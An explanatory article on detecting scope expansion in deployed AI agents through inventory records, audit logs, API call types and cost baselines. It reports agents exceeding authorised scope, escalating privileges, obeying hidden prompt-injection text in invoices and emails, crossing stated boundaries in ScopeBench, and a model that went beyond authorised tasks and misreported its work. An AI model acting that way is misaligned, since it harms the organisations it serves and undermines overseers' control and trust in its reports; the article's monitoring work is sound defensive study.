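# Detecting scope expansion in deployed AI agents from API calls, audit trails and costs

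## What an organisation approves when it deploys an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, with credentials that let it act on other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix IT faults and process invoices. Before an agent starts work, someone with authority should decide which tasks it may perform, which tools and data it may use, which actions it may take and what limits apply. The organisation should record this approved scope in an inventory with one entry for each agent it runs.

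Scope expansion occurs when people use an agent, or the agent acts, beyond the approved scope, whatever the cause and whether or not its permissions allowed it. The risk assessment covered the agent as it was when approved, so nobody has assessed later changes. New types of request to other systems, new systems in the logs and unexpected costs can each reveal scope expansion, but only if there is a written scope to compare them with.

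### How a deployed agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. The agent platform is ordinary software that runs around the model and gives it instructions, a task and a description of each available tool. A tool is a function that the platform can run, such as fetching a purchase order by its number. A connector is a ready-made set of tools for one service. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the platform turns the request into an application programming interface (API) call, which is a structured message to another program. The platform then adds the reply to the text that the model processes next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final result or the platform stops it.

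Nobody writes an agent's sequence of calls in advance. The agent may make different calls to process two similar invoices, which makes it harder to monitor than a script with fixed steps.

Each call carries a credential, such as a password, key or token, that identifies an account. The receiving system checks whether that account has permission for the operation. It does not check the approval, which is usually stored in a different database or a document. If the account has permission to read every mailbox in the company, the mail server will let the agent read any of them, even if the approval covers only one.

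An agent may run under its own account or that of the person using it. *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, from the International Foundation for Information Technology (IF4IT), a company that publishes guidance for IT departments, describes agents as software actors that each work under their own non-human identity. The FSI Agent Governance Framework's *Governance Fundamentals* (2026) says that agents on Microsoft 365 generally run with the identity and permissions of the person who calls them. The same agent can then reach far more folders when the finance director uses it than when a clerk does.

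This activity leaves records in logs and bills. The platform can log the instructions, tool requests and results, while the receiving systems can log which account did what to which resource and when. Together these logs form the audit trail. Model providers commonly charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for both input and output text, and other services may charge by the call or by computing time.

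Calls are easier to compare over time when each is reduced to its API call type, which consists of the service, the operation, and whether the call reads, writes or executes. The type leaves out details such as record numbers, so a thousand fetches of different purchase orders all have the same type.

### What the inventory record holds

IF4IT's inventory guide, *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices*, deliberately sets a low bar for a first record, which needs six things: what the agent is, what it does, who owns it, what authority it holds, which systems and data it can reach, and its life-cycle stage. The owner is the named person who answers for the agent and for the accuracy of its record. IF4IT prefers a partial record with a named owner to waiting for a complete one. It accepts a shared spreadsheet as a starting point and makes none of its fields mandatory.

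Six short answers are enough to find the responsible person, but they are too coarse for monitoring. For example, "May process invoices" could accurately describe an agent's authority, but no one could check a log entry against it.

A finer definition comes from *Spec: Scope Creep Detection*, part of the openly published FSI Agent Governance Framework (FSI-AgentGov). It divides the approved scope into five parts:

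- the tools and connectors the agent may use, with the operations allowed on each (read, write or execute);
- the data sources it may use, down to particular sites, folders or tables;
- the sensitivity labels it may and may not touch, a label being a tag such as Internal, Confidential or Restricted that an organisation attaches to its documents;
- the categories of action it may take, chosen from Read, Generate, DraftWrite, Notify, Execute, Block and Escalate, with an explicit entry and limits for anything under Execute;
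- bounds on volume and timing, such as a maximum number of actions per minute or notifications per hour, and a restriction to business hours where the organisation needs one.

The specification calls the whole a "scope baseline", meaning what someone approved. It differs from an observed baseline, which is a statistical description of what the agent usually does.

FSI-AgentGov has little formal authority. A GitHub account named judeper publishes it, and FSI-AgentGov's *CSA Quick Reference* describes it as open source, community-maintained, and neither a Microsoft product nor endorsed by Microsoft. It is written for US financial firms that run agents on Microsoft 365 and carries a warning that it is not legal or compliance advice. The framework requires a scope definition for agents in the highest risk class and for team agents that handle confidential data or start actions. The stated reason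 is a 2026 report by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, on agents that act beyond their intended scope and authority. Firms in other industries can still use the five parts, which work on any platform even though the examples name many Microsoft products.

IF4IT's minimum record covers what the agent *can* reach, while FSI-AgentGov's lists cover what it *may* use. A careful record includes both, because an agent that can reach more than it may use can exceed its approval without meeting a technical barrier.

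Three more fields are worth recording. *Control 3.1*, FSI-AgentGov's page on inventories, adds an identifier that never changes, so an investigator can link the record to entries in other systems. IF4IT adds a named person with authority to stop the agent. IBM's description of agent registries includes the model version.

### The record of an invoice agent

Suppose a company deploys an agent in its accounts payable department. The agent may read the invoice mailbox, read purchase orders and create draft payments, which a staff member checks and releases. The agent's record follows.

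| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AGT-014 |
| What it is | Agent on the company's own platform, with its own service account; model version 1, instructions version 1 |
| What it does | Matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and prepares payments for a person to release |
| Owner | Ruth Keller, accounts payable manager |
| Person who can stop it | Jan Peeters, IT operations |
| Approval | Finance director, 1 June 2026 |
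| Tools and operations | Mail system: read messages. Purchasing system: read purchase orders. Payment system: create draft payments |
| Data sources | The invoice mailbox; purchase orders |
| Sensitivity labels | Allowed: Internal, Confidential. Prohibited: Restricted |
| Permitted actions | Read, DraftWrite |
| Volume and timing | At most 60 API calls a minute, at any hour |
| Expected load | 1,000 invoices a month, 10 API calls each (an estimate, not a limit) |
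| What the credentials permit | Everything above, and also supplier contracts, because the purchasing system has only one read role |
| Status | Active |

The ten calls for each invoice are four mailbox reads (the message, its attachment and two earlier messages from the supplier), five purchase order reads, and one call that creates a draft payment. Over a month, that makes 4,000 + 5,000 + 1,000 = 10,000 calls of only three types.

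These entries make it easy to tell whether some actions are in scope. Releasing a payment falls under Execute, which the record does not permit. Reading a supplier contract is also outside the approved scope, although the purchasing system would accept the credential and log an ordinary successful read.

Other entries constrain the agent less than they seem to. A rate limit of 60 calls a minute allows 2,592,000 calls in a 30-day month, about 259 times the expected load. The limit would slow down a runaway loop, but it would not detect a doubling of the agent's workload.

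The five parts also don't capture purpose. Suppose employees start sending travel expenses to the invoice mailbox, and the agent prepares draft payments for them. The tools, data sources, labels, actions and volume all stay within the approved lists. Only the plain sentence under "What it does", which mentions supplier invoices, shows that this is a new task. That sentence comes from IF4IT's minimum record, and dropping it in favour of the more technical fields would be a mistake.

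### How scope grows after approval

Agents change faster than most of the things an IT department inventories. IF4IT points out that an agent may receive new instructions, a different model, more tools, broader permissions or a wider audience without a formal change event. These changes can happen without bad intent, and most look like maintenance.

A new connector is the clearest case. Someone in accounts payable links the agent to the company chat so it can ask colleagues about missing order numbers. The agent can now send messages, an action its record does not include.

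An agent's permissions can widen without anyone changing the agent itself. For example, an administrator tidying up access rights might add the agent's account to a finance group whose role covers every finance mailbox. The agent could then access all of those mailboxes, although its settings would look the same as before.

Changed instructions are harder to spot because the change is a sentence of ordinary language. The harmless-sounding instruction "If no purchase order matches, look for other supporting documents" would lead the invoice agent to read supplier contracts, which its credentials already allow. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) lists ambiguous instructions and integrations with more access than they need among the common causes of scope violations.

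An agent may take different steps after its model is replaced, even if its instructions and tools stay the same, because the model's output determines which tool the agent uses next. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 2,000 technology executives, reports that the average useful life of an AI model was roughly 14 months. An inventory record that nobody has updated for two years therefore probably describes a model that is no longer in use.

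A new group of users brings new requests. If the company opens the invoice agent to a subsidiary, the agent will receive invoices under other contracts and perhaps other tax rules, which the finance director never considered. If the agent runs with its users' permissions, the new group also changes what the agent can access.

An inventory is most likely to miss scope expansion caused by hand-offs from other agents. Say a travel-booking agent starts forwarding hotel bills to the invoice agent. Neither agent has a new tool or permission, and each record still looks right on its own. IF4IT gives each agent its own record and represents groups of agents by linking their records, so the hand-off appears in the inventory only if somebody enters the link.

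Finally, an agent can exceed its scope even when nothing around it has changed. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of an IT ticket agent with access to both the ticket system and a cloud console. While trying to fix a fault, it raises its own privileges or alters a configuration without authorisation. This is an illustration, not a reported incident, but it follows directly from how agents work, because they are given a goal and choose their own steps to reach it.

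### How common the problem is

The most widely circulated figure comes from *Agents Without Guardrails*, an August 2026 report by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). In it, 65% of respondents said that an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. EMA wrote the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications, APIs and agents and so benefits from alarm about them. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the sample as 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 91% of them worked in technology functions and 71% worked at organisations headquartered in North America.

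The 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss, caught before material harm, according to TechInformed. Just over a third knew of no such event and 1% were unsure. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* presents the 29% as a share of the affected companies only. That must be a mistake, because the exact values, 29.2% and 35.6%, add up to 64.8%. In the sample of 202, they correspond to 59 and 72 respondents, 131 in all.

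If those 202 people were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 6.6 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the percentage counts organisations where something happened at least once, not agents that misbehaved. If a company has 100 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of leaving its scope in a given year, the chance of at least one event that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A figure like EMA's is therefore compatible both with agents that stay in scope nearly all the time and with agents that leave it every week.

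Self-reports can also miss events or count things that were not violations. Respondents can only report what somebody noticed, and about 46% of them could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. A "no" from such an organisation is weak evidence that its agents stayed within scope. Respondents also decide for themselves what "intended scope" means, and if no one wrote the scope down, they cannot tell a surprising action from an unapproved one in hindsight.

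In the passage that IT Brew quotes, EMA also attributes the incidents directly to a widening gap between agents' standing permissions and what each task needs. The survey does show loose permissions. Only 33% of respondents gave new agents just the access required for the task, although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. EMA's explanation is plausible, but EMA has not tested it, and a single round of questions cannot show that loose permissions caused the incidents.

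A second survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. It has the same weakness as the first, because a security vendor, Zenity, commissioned it. According to the Alliance's summary, the 53% answered "occasionally" or "sometimes" and 8% answered "never", which leaves 39% with some other answer. Together, the two surveys make it unlikely that scope expansion is rare among large organisations with agents, but they do not give a usable rate for a single agent.

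According to IBM's page about agent sprawl, 18% of organisations maintain a current and complete inventory "of their AI agents", a figure that is often repeated. The page credits IBM's research arm, the IBM Institute for Business Value. The figure probably comes from the institute's *AI in motion* (2026), a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries, run with the Dubai Future Foundation in late 2025 and early 2026. There the 18% refers to an *AI inventory*, and the study counts models, assistants and workflows as AI assets, as well as agents. A company with a perfect list of its agents and a poor list of its models could therefore fall outside the 18%. IBM also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI governance software and the study recommends investing in that kind of platform.

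EMA's respondents look better organised, because around half seem to have had an automated, central inventory of all their agents (47% lacked one). The two results need not conflict, since an automated, central list can still have gaps. Neither survey checked any inventory against the agents actually running. The executives who answered could not easily have done so either, because an unregistered agent would be missing from the list they would consult.

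## What counts as scope expansion

EMA's respondents had to decide for themselves what "intended scope" meant. Two people will only classify the same log entry in the same way if they keep four sets of actions apart:

- the approved set, which is the approved scope in the agent's inventory record;
- the permitted set, which is what other systems will accept from the agent's credentials;
- the usual set, which is what the agent has done in the past, as summarised in its observed baseline;
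- the current set, which is what the agent did, or tried to do, in the period under review.

An action is a scope expansion if it is in the current set but not in the approved set. The permitted and usual sets don't affect whether an action counts, but they cause much of the confusion because access control compares requests with the permitted set and anomaly detection compares them with the usual set.

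An attempt to exceed the agent's scope counts as scope expansion even if it fails. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents respect stated boundaries, also counts a call that crosses the boundary as a violation even if the target returns an error. It does not count text in which the model only considers crossing.

The invoice agent from the previous section could produce the following combinations.

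| What the agent did | Approved | Permitted | Usual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes | In scope |
| Read its first purchase order labelled Confidential | Yes | Yes | No | New, but in scope |
| Tried to create a draft payment after an administrator removed its payment role by mistake | Yes | No | Yes | In scope; a fault to repair |
| Read a supplier contract for the first time | No | Yes | No | Expansion |
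| Read a supplier contract, as it has every week since launch | No | Yes | Yes | Expansion |
| Tried to release a payment, which the payment system refused | No | No | No | Expansion, though blocked |

The finance director allowed Confidential data on 1 June. If the first order containing such data arrives in October, an alert about a new sensitivity label is accurate, but the record needs no correction.

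The first contract read, by contrast, goes beyond the record but causes no refused request or failed login, because the access control is configured to allow it.

Contract reads that began at launch are the hardest to find. Suppose the agent's original instructions told it to check invoice prices against supplier contracts. A baseline built in June would already include those reads, so a monitor that compared December with June would not detect the expansion. Someone therefore has to compare a new baseline with the inventory record before using it to judge anything else.

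### How a learning baseline absorbs growth

A monitoring tool can recalculate the observed baseline every month to keep up with legitimate changes in workload. The same recalculation hides slow growth.

Suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 calls in its first month and 5% more each month after that. After twelve months of growth it makes 10,000 × 1.05¹² ≈ 17,959 calls a month, about 80% more than in the first month. Suppose also that a monitor raises an alert when a month's total is at least 25% above the average of the previous three months. If the current month has *x* calls, the previous three had *x*/1.05, *x*/1.05² and *x*/1.05³, which average about 0.908*x*. The current month's total is therefore 1/0.908 ≈ 1.10 times that average. This ratio stays the same as long as growth is constant, so the monitor never raises an alert, even though the monthly total more than triples in two years.

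A longer window helps somewhat. Against the average of the previous twelve months, the same growth gives a ratio of 1.35 and triggers the alert. But growth of 3% a month, which is still 43% a year, gives a ratio of only 1.21 and doesn't trigger it. The longer window also takes more time to adjust after a legitimate change, such as the arrival of a large new supplier.

A baseline can come to treat a new kind of action as normal even faster. If the monitor keeps a list of API call types and automatically adds each new one, only the first contract read raises an alert, even if nobody investigates it.

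Chetan Arora, who directs software and cybersecurity education at Monash University's IT faculty, described the same pattern to The Indian Express. An agent gains access to more tools and systems without anyone reassessing whether it still needs them, and no single moment looks like an incident.

### What a written scope adds

The agent's activity changes a learned baseline, but only a person with authority can change the approved scope. If the finance director had set a limit of 15,000 calls a month, the agent would exceed it after nine months of growth, at 15,513 calls, however gradual that growth was.

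That would be a hard signal, meaning an observation that contradicts a written limit. The actual record gives 10,000 calls only as an estimate, so the growth is a soft signal, meaning unusual activity that breaks no written limit. The company may simply be receiving more invoices.

One objection to using written scopes as a fixed reference is that they are often too vague. Arora argues that organisations deploy agents without specifying what the agents may do, then check them against an unwritten sense of good behaviour. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that agents fill in whatever their instructions leave open, and that an outsider can hardly distinguish this from autonomy.

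Careful drafting reduces the problem but does not remove it. ScopeBench makes a rubric available to human graders that lists the forbidden systems, identities and operations for each task, but five annotators were unanimous on only 68 of 100 agent runs. They were unanimous on 88.1% of individual calls, so much of the disagreement about a run may concern only one or two calls. When Caldwell and colleagues rewrote casual boundaries as formal rules of engagement, the overall violation rate also did not change significantly.

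The objection is a good reason to write scopes as lists of tools, operations and data sources, but not a reason to rely on the baseline instead. The invoice agent's record makes clear whether it may read supplier contracts. The record does not make clear whether the agent may process a credit note from a supplier, but the owner can ask the finance director and write the answer down. A baseline can only show how often the agent has processed credit notes before.

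### Privilege creep

Privilege creep concerns the set of actions an agent is permitted to take, and it can occur without the agent doing anything wrong. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a capability that stays reachable after the last step that justified it. The paper distinguishes four kinds of authority: what a step requires, what someone has granted, what active credentials can reach, and what the agent exercises.

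To process an invoice, the agent needs access to the mailbox, then purchase orders, then draft payments. If it holds all three permissions throughout, two are unnecessary at each step, which makes six "capability-steps" of excess by their measure. Half of these come from permissions granted too early: purchase orders and draft payments during the first step, and draft payments during the second. The other half are privilege creep: the mailbox during the second step, and the mailbox and purchase orders during the third. Granting each permission only when the agent first needs it removes the early half. Removing the rest requires a person or software to withdraw each permission after use.

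CreepScope applies this count to 12 workflows of four to seven steps in storage, communication and cloud operations. The researchers wrote the workflows, decided which capability each step needed, and replayed identical requests under four permission rules. The table gives the average excess per workflow, in capability-steps.

| Permission rule | Granted too early | Kept after last use | Never needed | Total |
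|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every capability in the domain, throughout | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 |
| Every capability the task needs, throughout | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Each capability from its first use, never withdrawn | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Each capability only during its own step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing an agent's full access to what its task needs removes most of the excess permissions but none of the privilege creep.

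In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2 7B, read a simulated email, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, the model then received a fake delivery receipt containing a request to send a second message to an outsider. It tried to do so in all 12. The message went out in the nine runs where the model still had permission to send, but not in the three where that permission had expired. The model completed its original task in all 24 runs.

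These results show how the mechanism works but provide little evidence of how often it causes harm. The fourth rule is guaranteed to score zero because it uses the researchers' knowledge of what each step needs, which a real company would have to infer. The second experiment used one model, one workflow and one planted request, and all three repetitions of each condition had the same outcome.

Privilege creep also builds up over longer periods. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey agents that keep memories, credentials and permissions between tasks, and warn that a stored credential can keep working long after its user meant it to expire. It is privilege creep if the invoice agent's company moves all its purchase orders to a new system but leaves the agent's account on the old one active. It becomes scope expansion only if the agent uses that account for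 something outside its record. Reading supplier contracts, by contrast, is scope expansion without privilege creep, because no approved task ever required the contracts.

### Ordinary variation and hijacking

An agent's activity can vary widely while it stays in scope. An invoice with a missing attachment may take seven mailbox reads instead of four. A busy December may bring 1,500 invoices instead of 1,000, which at ten calls each raises the month's total by 50%, but every call is still in the approved set. Reading a single contract is scope expansion, even if it is only one of 10,000 calls that month, because contracts are outside that set.

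Hijacking can cause scope expansion. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, for example as white text in a PDF invoice, and the model treats them as part of its task. If the hidden text tells the invoice agent to fetch a supplier contract, the result is both a hijacking and an expansion. If it tells the agent to ignore a difference between the invoiced and ordered amounts, the agent still only reads an invoice and drafts a payment. The agent has been hijacked and the draft is wrong, but its scope hasn't expanded, because its record allows every action it took.

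The company's response depends on the cause. After a hijacking, it needs to find the attacker's document and check what else the agent read, including weeks earlier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. If the cause is a badly worded instruction, the company can correct it and has no attacker to look for.

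### Cases that strain the definition

NordLayer, a security vendor, reported a case in which an agent followed its instructions and still exposed passwords. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for a human resources system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

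Whether the reads count as scope expansion depends on how specifically the approval describes the data. If the approval covers the file, reading the file is in scope, and the company approved too much. If it covers only the token, or excludes data labelled Restricted and the passwords carry that label, every session was a scope expansion. The project's instructions do not settle this, because an engineer who can edit them may not have the authority to approve access to production passwords. A baseline learned during those three weeks would have recorded the reads as normal.

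In a fresh copy of the project without the file, the assistant next retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs can read and that often contain passwords. This step is easier to judge because an approval limited to the file or the token would not cover it. The account comes from a company that sells this kind of monitoring, and TechRadar does not mention any independent confirmation.

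In a second NordLayer case, the official connection between an assistant and the company's documentation appeared to block certain pages. An employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and it did. The pages an assistant is allowed to access can therefore depend on the route it uses. If the approval named only the official connection, using the token was a scope expansion, and the employee initiated it.

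An agent can also combine approved steps into something nobody approved. Chu notes that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when no single action is harmful. Suppose the invoice agent reads a Confidential purchase order from one supplier and copies the agreed prices into the reference field of a draft payment to a competitor. When a staff member releases the payment, the competitor sees the prices. Reading the order and drafting the payment are both approved, and both use the same types of API call that the agent makes for any other invoice.

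Both calls would pass if each were checked separately against the lists of tools, data and actions. Together they still expand the agent's scope, because the record limits the agent to matching invoices and preparing payments, and disclosing prices is neither. To detect this automatically, the company would need a rule about where data may go, for example that information from one supplier's orders must not appear in a payment to another supplier.

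Two agents can together do what neither could do alone, even if each stays within its own record. Suppose the invoice agent may draft payments to any supplier on file, and a second agent may add suppliers and their bank details. Many companies do not let one employee do both, because that employee could invent a supplier and pay it. The two agents together could add an invented supplier and draft a payment to it, though a person would still have to release the payment.

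Scope expansion is defined for one agent and its record, so neither agent has expanded its scope. The company has failed to approve or forbid what the two agents can do together. It can fix this by linking their records and writing a limit for the pair, such as a ban on paying a supplier that an agent added without human review. Breaking that limit would count as scope expansion.

Arora's real example of group-level risk is the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in a break-in during a July 2026 evaluation. He says that none of them looked suspicious individually. This supports his point about detection, but it is a poor example of agents staying in scope, because an agent that helps break into another organisation has already gone beyond what any ordinary approval allows. Arora also points out that when agents from two companies work together, neither company can see the whole exchange.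 In that case, the invoice agent's owner could write a joint limit but could not fully check whether the agents stayed within it.

### Whether agents keep to a stated boundary

ScopeBench, built by the security company dreadnode, measures how reliably agents obey the limits in their instructions. It uses 30 simulated security tests of web applications. In each test, the agent has to find a secret code that it can reach only by crossing a stated boundary, so an agent that submits the code has broken the rules unless the task has an unintended loophole.

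In one task, the agent gets an ordinary user's login to a helpdesk and has to find out whether that user can read a restricted ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket but may not change its owner. The helpdesk blocks the direct request, but an internal function lets any user take over the ticket and then read it. The helpdesk permits the takeover, but it isn't approved for the task, as with the supplier contracts in the invoice example.

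The researchers ran eight models three times on each task under three sets of instructions: one without limits, one with a casually worded boundary and one with a formal boundary. That made 2,160 runs, of which 1,440 had a boundary. Agents submitted the code in 227 of the 1,440. A second language model then read the full record of the other runs and reported violations in 331 more, bringing the total to 558, or 39% of the runs with a boundary. In 46 of those 331, the agent had crossed the boundary to get the code but did not submit it.

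The second model reported too many violations. A human expert checked 100 of the runs it had judged, including 50 it had reported as violations. The expert confirmed 36 of those 50 and found no violations among the other 50. If the same share holds for all 331 reports, about 238 were genuine and the overall rate falls to roughly 32%.

The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed in scope in 34.4% of its runs and Trinity Large Thinking in 86.7%. However, Trinity solved only 12.2% of the tasks when there were no limits, so it may often have stayed in scope because it was unable to reach the boundary. Greater ability did not always mean worse adherence, since Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the eight with 81.1% solved, stayed in scope in 70.0% of its runs.

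These rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish its task without breaking a rule. The tasks also resemble hacking contests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Dead ends do occur in practice, though, such as when the invoice agent receives an invoice with no matching purchase order. ScopeBench shows that an agent at a dead end may cross a clearly stated boundary even without an attacker or a change to its tools or permissions.

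In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because of scope expansion. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", and also cited the way it reported its work to users. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

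Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks and, in deciding to pause the release, had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence plausibly increases that risk, since a model that is less likely to stop at an obstacle is more likely to try another route, as an OpenAI agent did when an Australian Medicare portal refused it access.

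Weeks earlier, the previous version had done very well on a test of the same behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target 0% of the time, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, and Jain's remarks about GPT-6.1 did not include a comparable figure. Still, a company that relied on the 0% could not have assumed it would hold after the next model update.

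OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. An owner who reads only the agent's summary might therefore never learn that a system had refused a request and that the agent had then looked for another way in.

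## Changes in the types of API calls

An agent platform can log every tool request as it happens, so the log does not depend on how the agent later describes its work. A monitor has to reduce each request to its call type before it can look for changes.

### From a request to a call type

When the invoice agent fetches purchase order 48213, the log might record the time, the account, the address of the purchasing system and the request `GET /purchase-orders/48213`. Monitoring software can turn this entry into a call type in four steps:

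1. It identifies the service from the destination. If the purchasing system has two addresses, both count as one service.
2. It replaces details that vary between records, such as order numbers, dates and search words, with a placeholder. The request becomes `GET /purchase-orders/{number}`.
3. It looks up the operation in a table that someone has prepared from the service's documentation. Here the operation is "fetch a purchase order".
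4. It takes from the same table whether the operation reads, writes or executes.

The software needs the table because the first word of a request doesn't reliably show whether the request reads or changes data. GET normally reads data and PATCH changes a record, but services use POST both to create payments and to run searches.

| Logged request | Service | Operation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /purchase-orders/48213` | Purchasing system | Fetch a purchase order | Read |
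| `GET /purchase-orders/48377` | Purchasing system | Fetch a purchase order | Read |
| `POST /purchase-orders/search` | Purchasing system | Search purchase orders | Read |
| `PATCH /suppliers/907` | Purchasing system | Update a supplier record | Write |
| `POST /payment-drafts` | Payment system | Create a draft payment | Write |

If an operation is missing from the table, the monitor should report it as unclassified, because dropping it would hide the calls that a new tool produces.

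If types are too coarse, a read and a write can count as the same type. For example, if all calls to the purchasing system had the same type, an agent that had only read orders could start changing suppliers' bank details without producing a new type. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) proposes sorting an agent's steps, including its planning, into four classes. File writes, commands and changes to data through an API all fall into the same default class. That may be enough to study an agent's general working style, but a monitor that used these classes could not tell a draft payment from an overwritten bank account number.

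If call types are too fine, routine calls look new. For example, if the order number stayed in the type, every new purchase order would create a new type, and the invoice agent could set off a thousand meaningless alerts a month.

A sensible rule is to keep a detail of an API call if the inventory record limits it. The invoice agent is approved for one mailbox, so "read the invoice mailbox" and "read another mailbox" should be different types. No limit depends on the message number, so the monitor can discard it.

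### Types outside the approved list

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices in its baseline month and makes 5,000 calls to read the mailbox, 4,000 to read purchase orders and 1,000 to draft payments. The total matches the estimate in its record, although the agent read slightly more mail and slightly fewer orders than expected.

An administrator then adds the agent's account to a group that maintains supplier records, and someone adds an instruction to keep supplier details up to date. The next month, the agent makes the same 10,000 calls, plus 1,900 reads and 100 updates of supplier records. Its volume rises by 20% to 12,000 calls, which would not trigger an alarm set to go off when volume triples.

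The simplest test compares each call type with the approved scope. The approved scope includes neither reading nor updating supplier records, so both types are hard signals from the first call. This test needs no baseline, so it works on the agent's first day. It does need someone to have translated the approved scope into call types. It also needs a log that shows which agent made each call, which is hard to get when several agents share an account.

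In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) turns this comparison into a measure called the Out-of-Role Action Rate. It is the share of an agent's actions that its contract, a list of permitted actions and parameters, does not allow. For the invoice agent, the rate is 2,000 / 12,000, or 16.7%. A high rate can point to drift, a badly specified contract or a compromised agent, according to Dehghantanha, so it does not show whether the agent or the record needs correcting.

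The rate also gives every action the same weight. If the agent had made only the 100 updates and none of the 1,900 reads, the rate would be 100 / 10,100, or about 1%. Yet the updates are the most serious part of the change, because one wrong bank account number can send a payment to a stranger. A list of unapproved call types with a count for each, starting with new writes, is more useful to the owner than a percentage.

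### Types the agent has never used before

A monitor can also compare each type of call with those in the observed baseline. In the example, this novelty test flags the same two types, since the agent had never accessed supplier records. The test is useful where the written scope is vague or missing. But novelty alone is weak evidence of scope expansion, and the test would miss the contract reads that began at launch.

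Commercial tools contain versions of this test. GuardDuty, a threat-detection service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can flag a user who retrieves data from a storage area they have never accessed before. Elastic, which sells search and security software, publishes a looser rule that raises an alert when an account issues an AWS command that is unusual for that account, even if the account has used it before. The rule comes with advice to check whether the command belongs to an expected workflow.

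A longer baseline reduces the number of false alerts the test raises. Suppose the invoice agent searches purchase orders by supplier name only when an invoice lacks an order number, which happens about once in 5,000 calls. If these searches occur independently, the chance that a baseline of 10,000 calls contains none is (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. With three months of data (30,000 calls), the chance falls to about 0.25%. A longer baseline helps much less with calls that cluster at the end of the financial year.

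### Shifts in the mix

An agent can also change what it does without using a single new type. A monitor can look for this by comparing the share of calls that each type makes up in two periods. Total variation distance measures the difference between two such mixes. If *pᵢ* is the share of type *i* in the baseline and *qᵢ* its share in the current period, the distance is

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

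where the sum runs over every type that appears in either period. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no type in common. The factor of one half is there because any share that one type gains, others must lose, so the plain sum counts each shift twice.

| Call type | Baseline month | Next month | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice mailbox | 5,000 (50.0%) | 5,000 (41.7%) | −8.3 |
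| Read purchase orders | 4,000 (40.0%) | 4,000 (33.3%) | −6.7 |
| Create draft payments | 1,000 (10.0%) | 1,000 (8.3%) | −1.7 |
| Read supplier records | 0 | 1,900 (15.8%) | +15.8 |
| Update supplier records | 0 | 100 (0.8%) | +0.8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 12,000 | |

The absolute changes add up to 33.3 percentage points, and the distance is half that, 16.7%. This equals the share of calls with new types, because the old types kept the same proportions relative to each other. If the agent had added only the 100 updates, the distance would be about 1%.

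No sensible threshold would catch a shift that small. If suppliers send a few more follow-up messages and the agent needs 5.5 mailbox reads per invoice instead of 5, the total rises to 10,500 calls and the mix shifts by 2.4%. By this measure, that harmless change is more than twice as large as the one that puts bank details at risk.

The mix test is more useful for approved calls that serve a new purpose. In the earlier case where employees send travel expenses to the invoice mailbox, suppose 500 claims arrive in a month and the agent reads two messages and creates one draft payment for each. Its monthly calls are now 6,000 mailbox reads, 4,000 order reads and 1,500 drafts. All of these call types are approved and familiar. Because travel claims have no purchase orders, however, the share of order reads falls from 40% to 34.8%, and the mix shifts by 5.2%. With only 50 claims, the shift would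 be about 0.6%, and the test would miss them.

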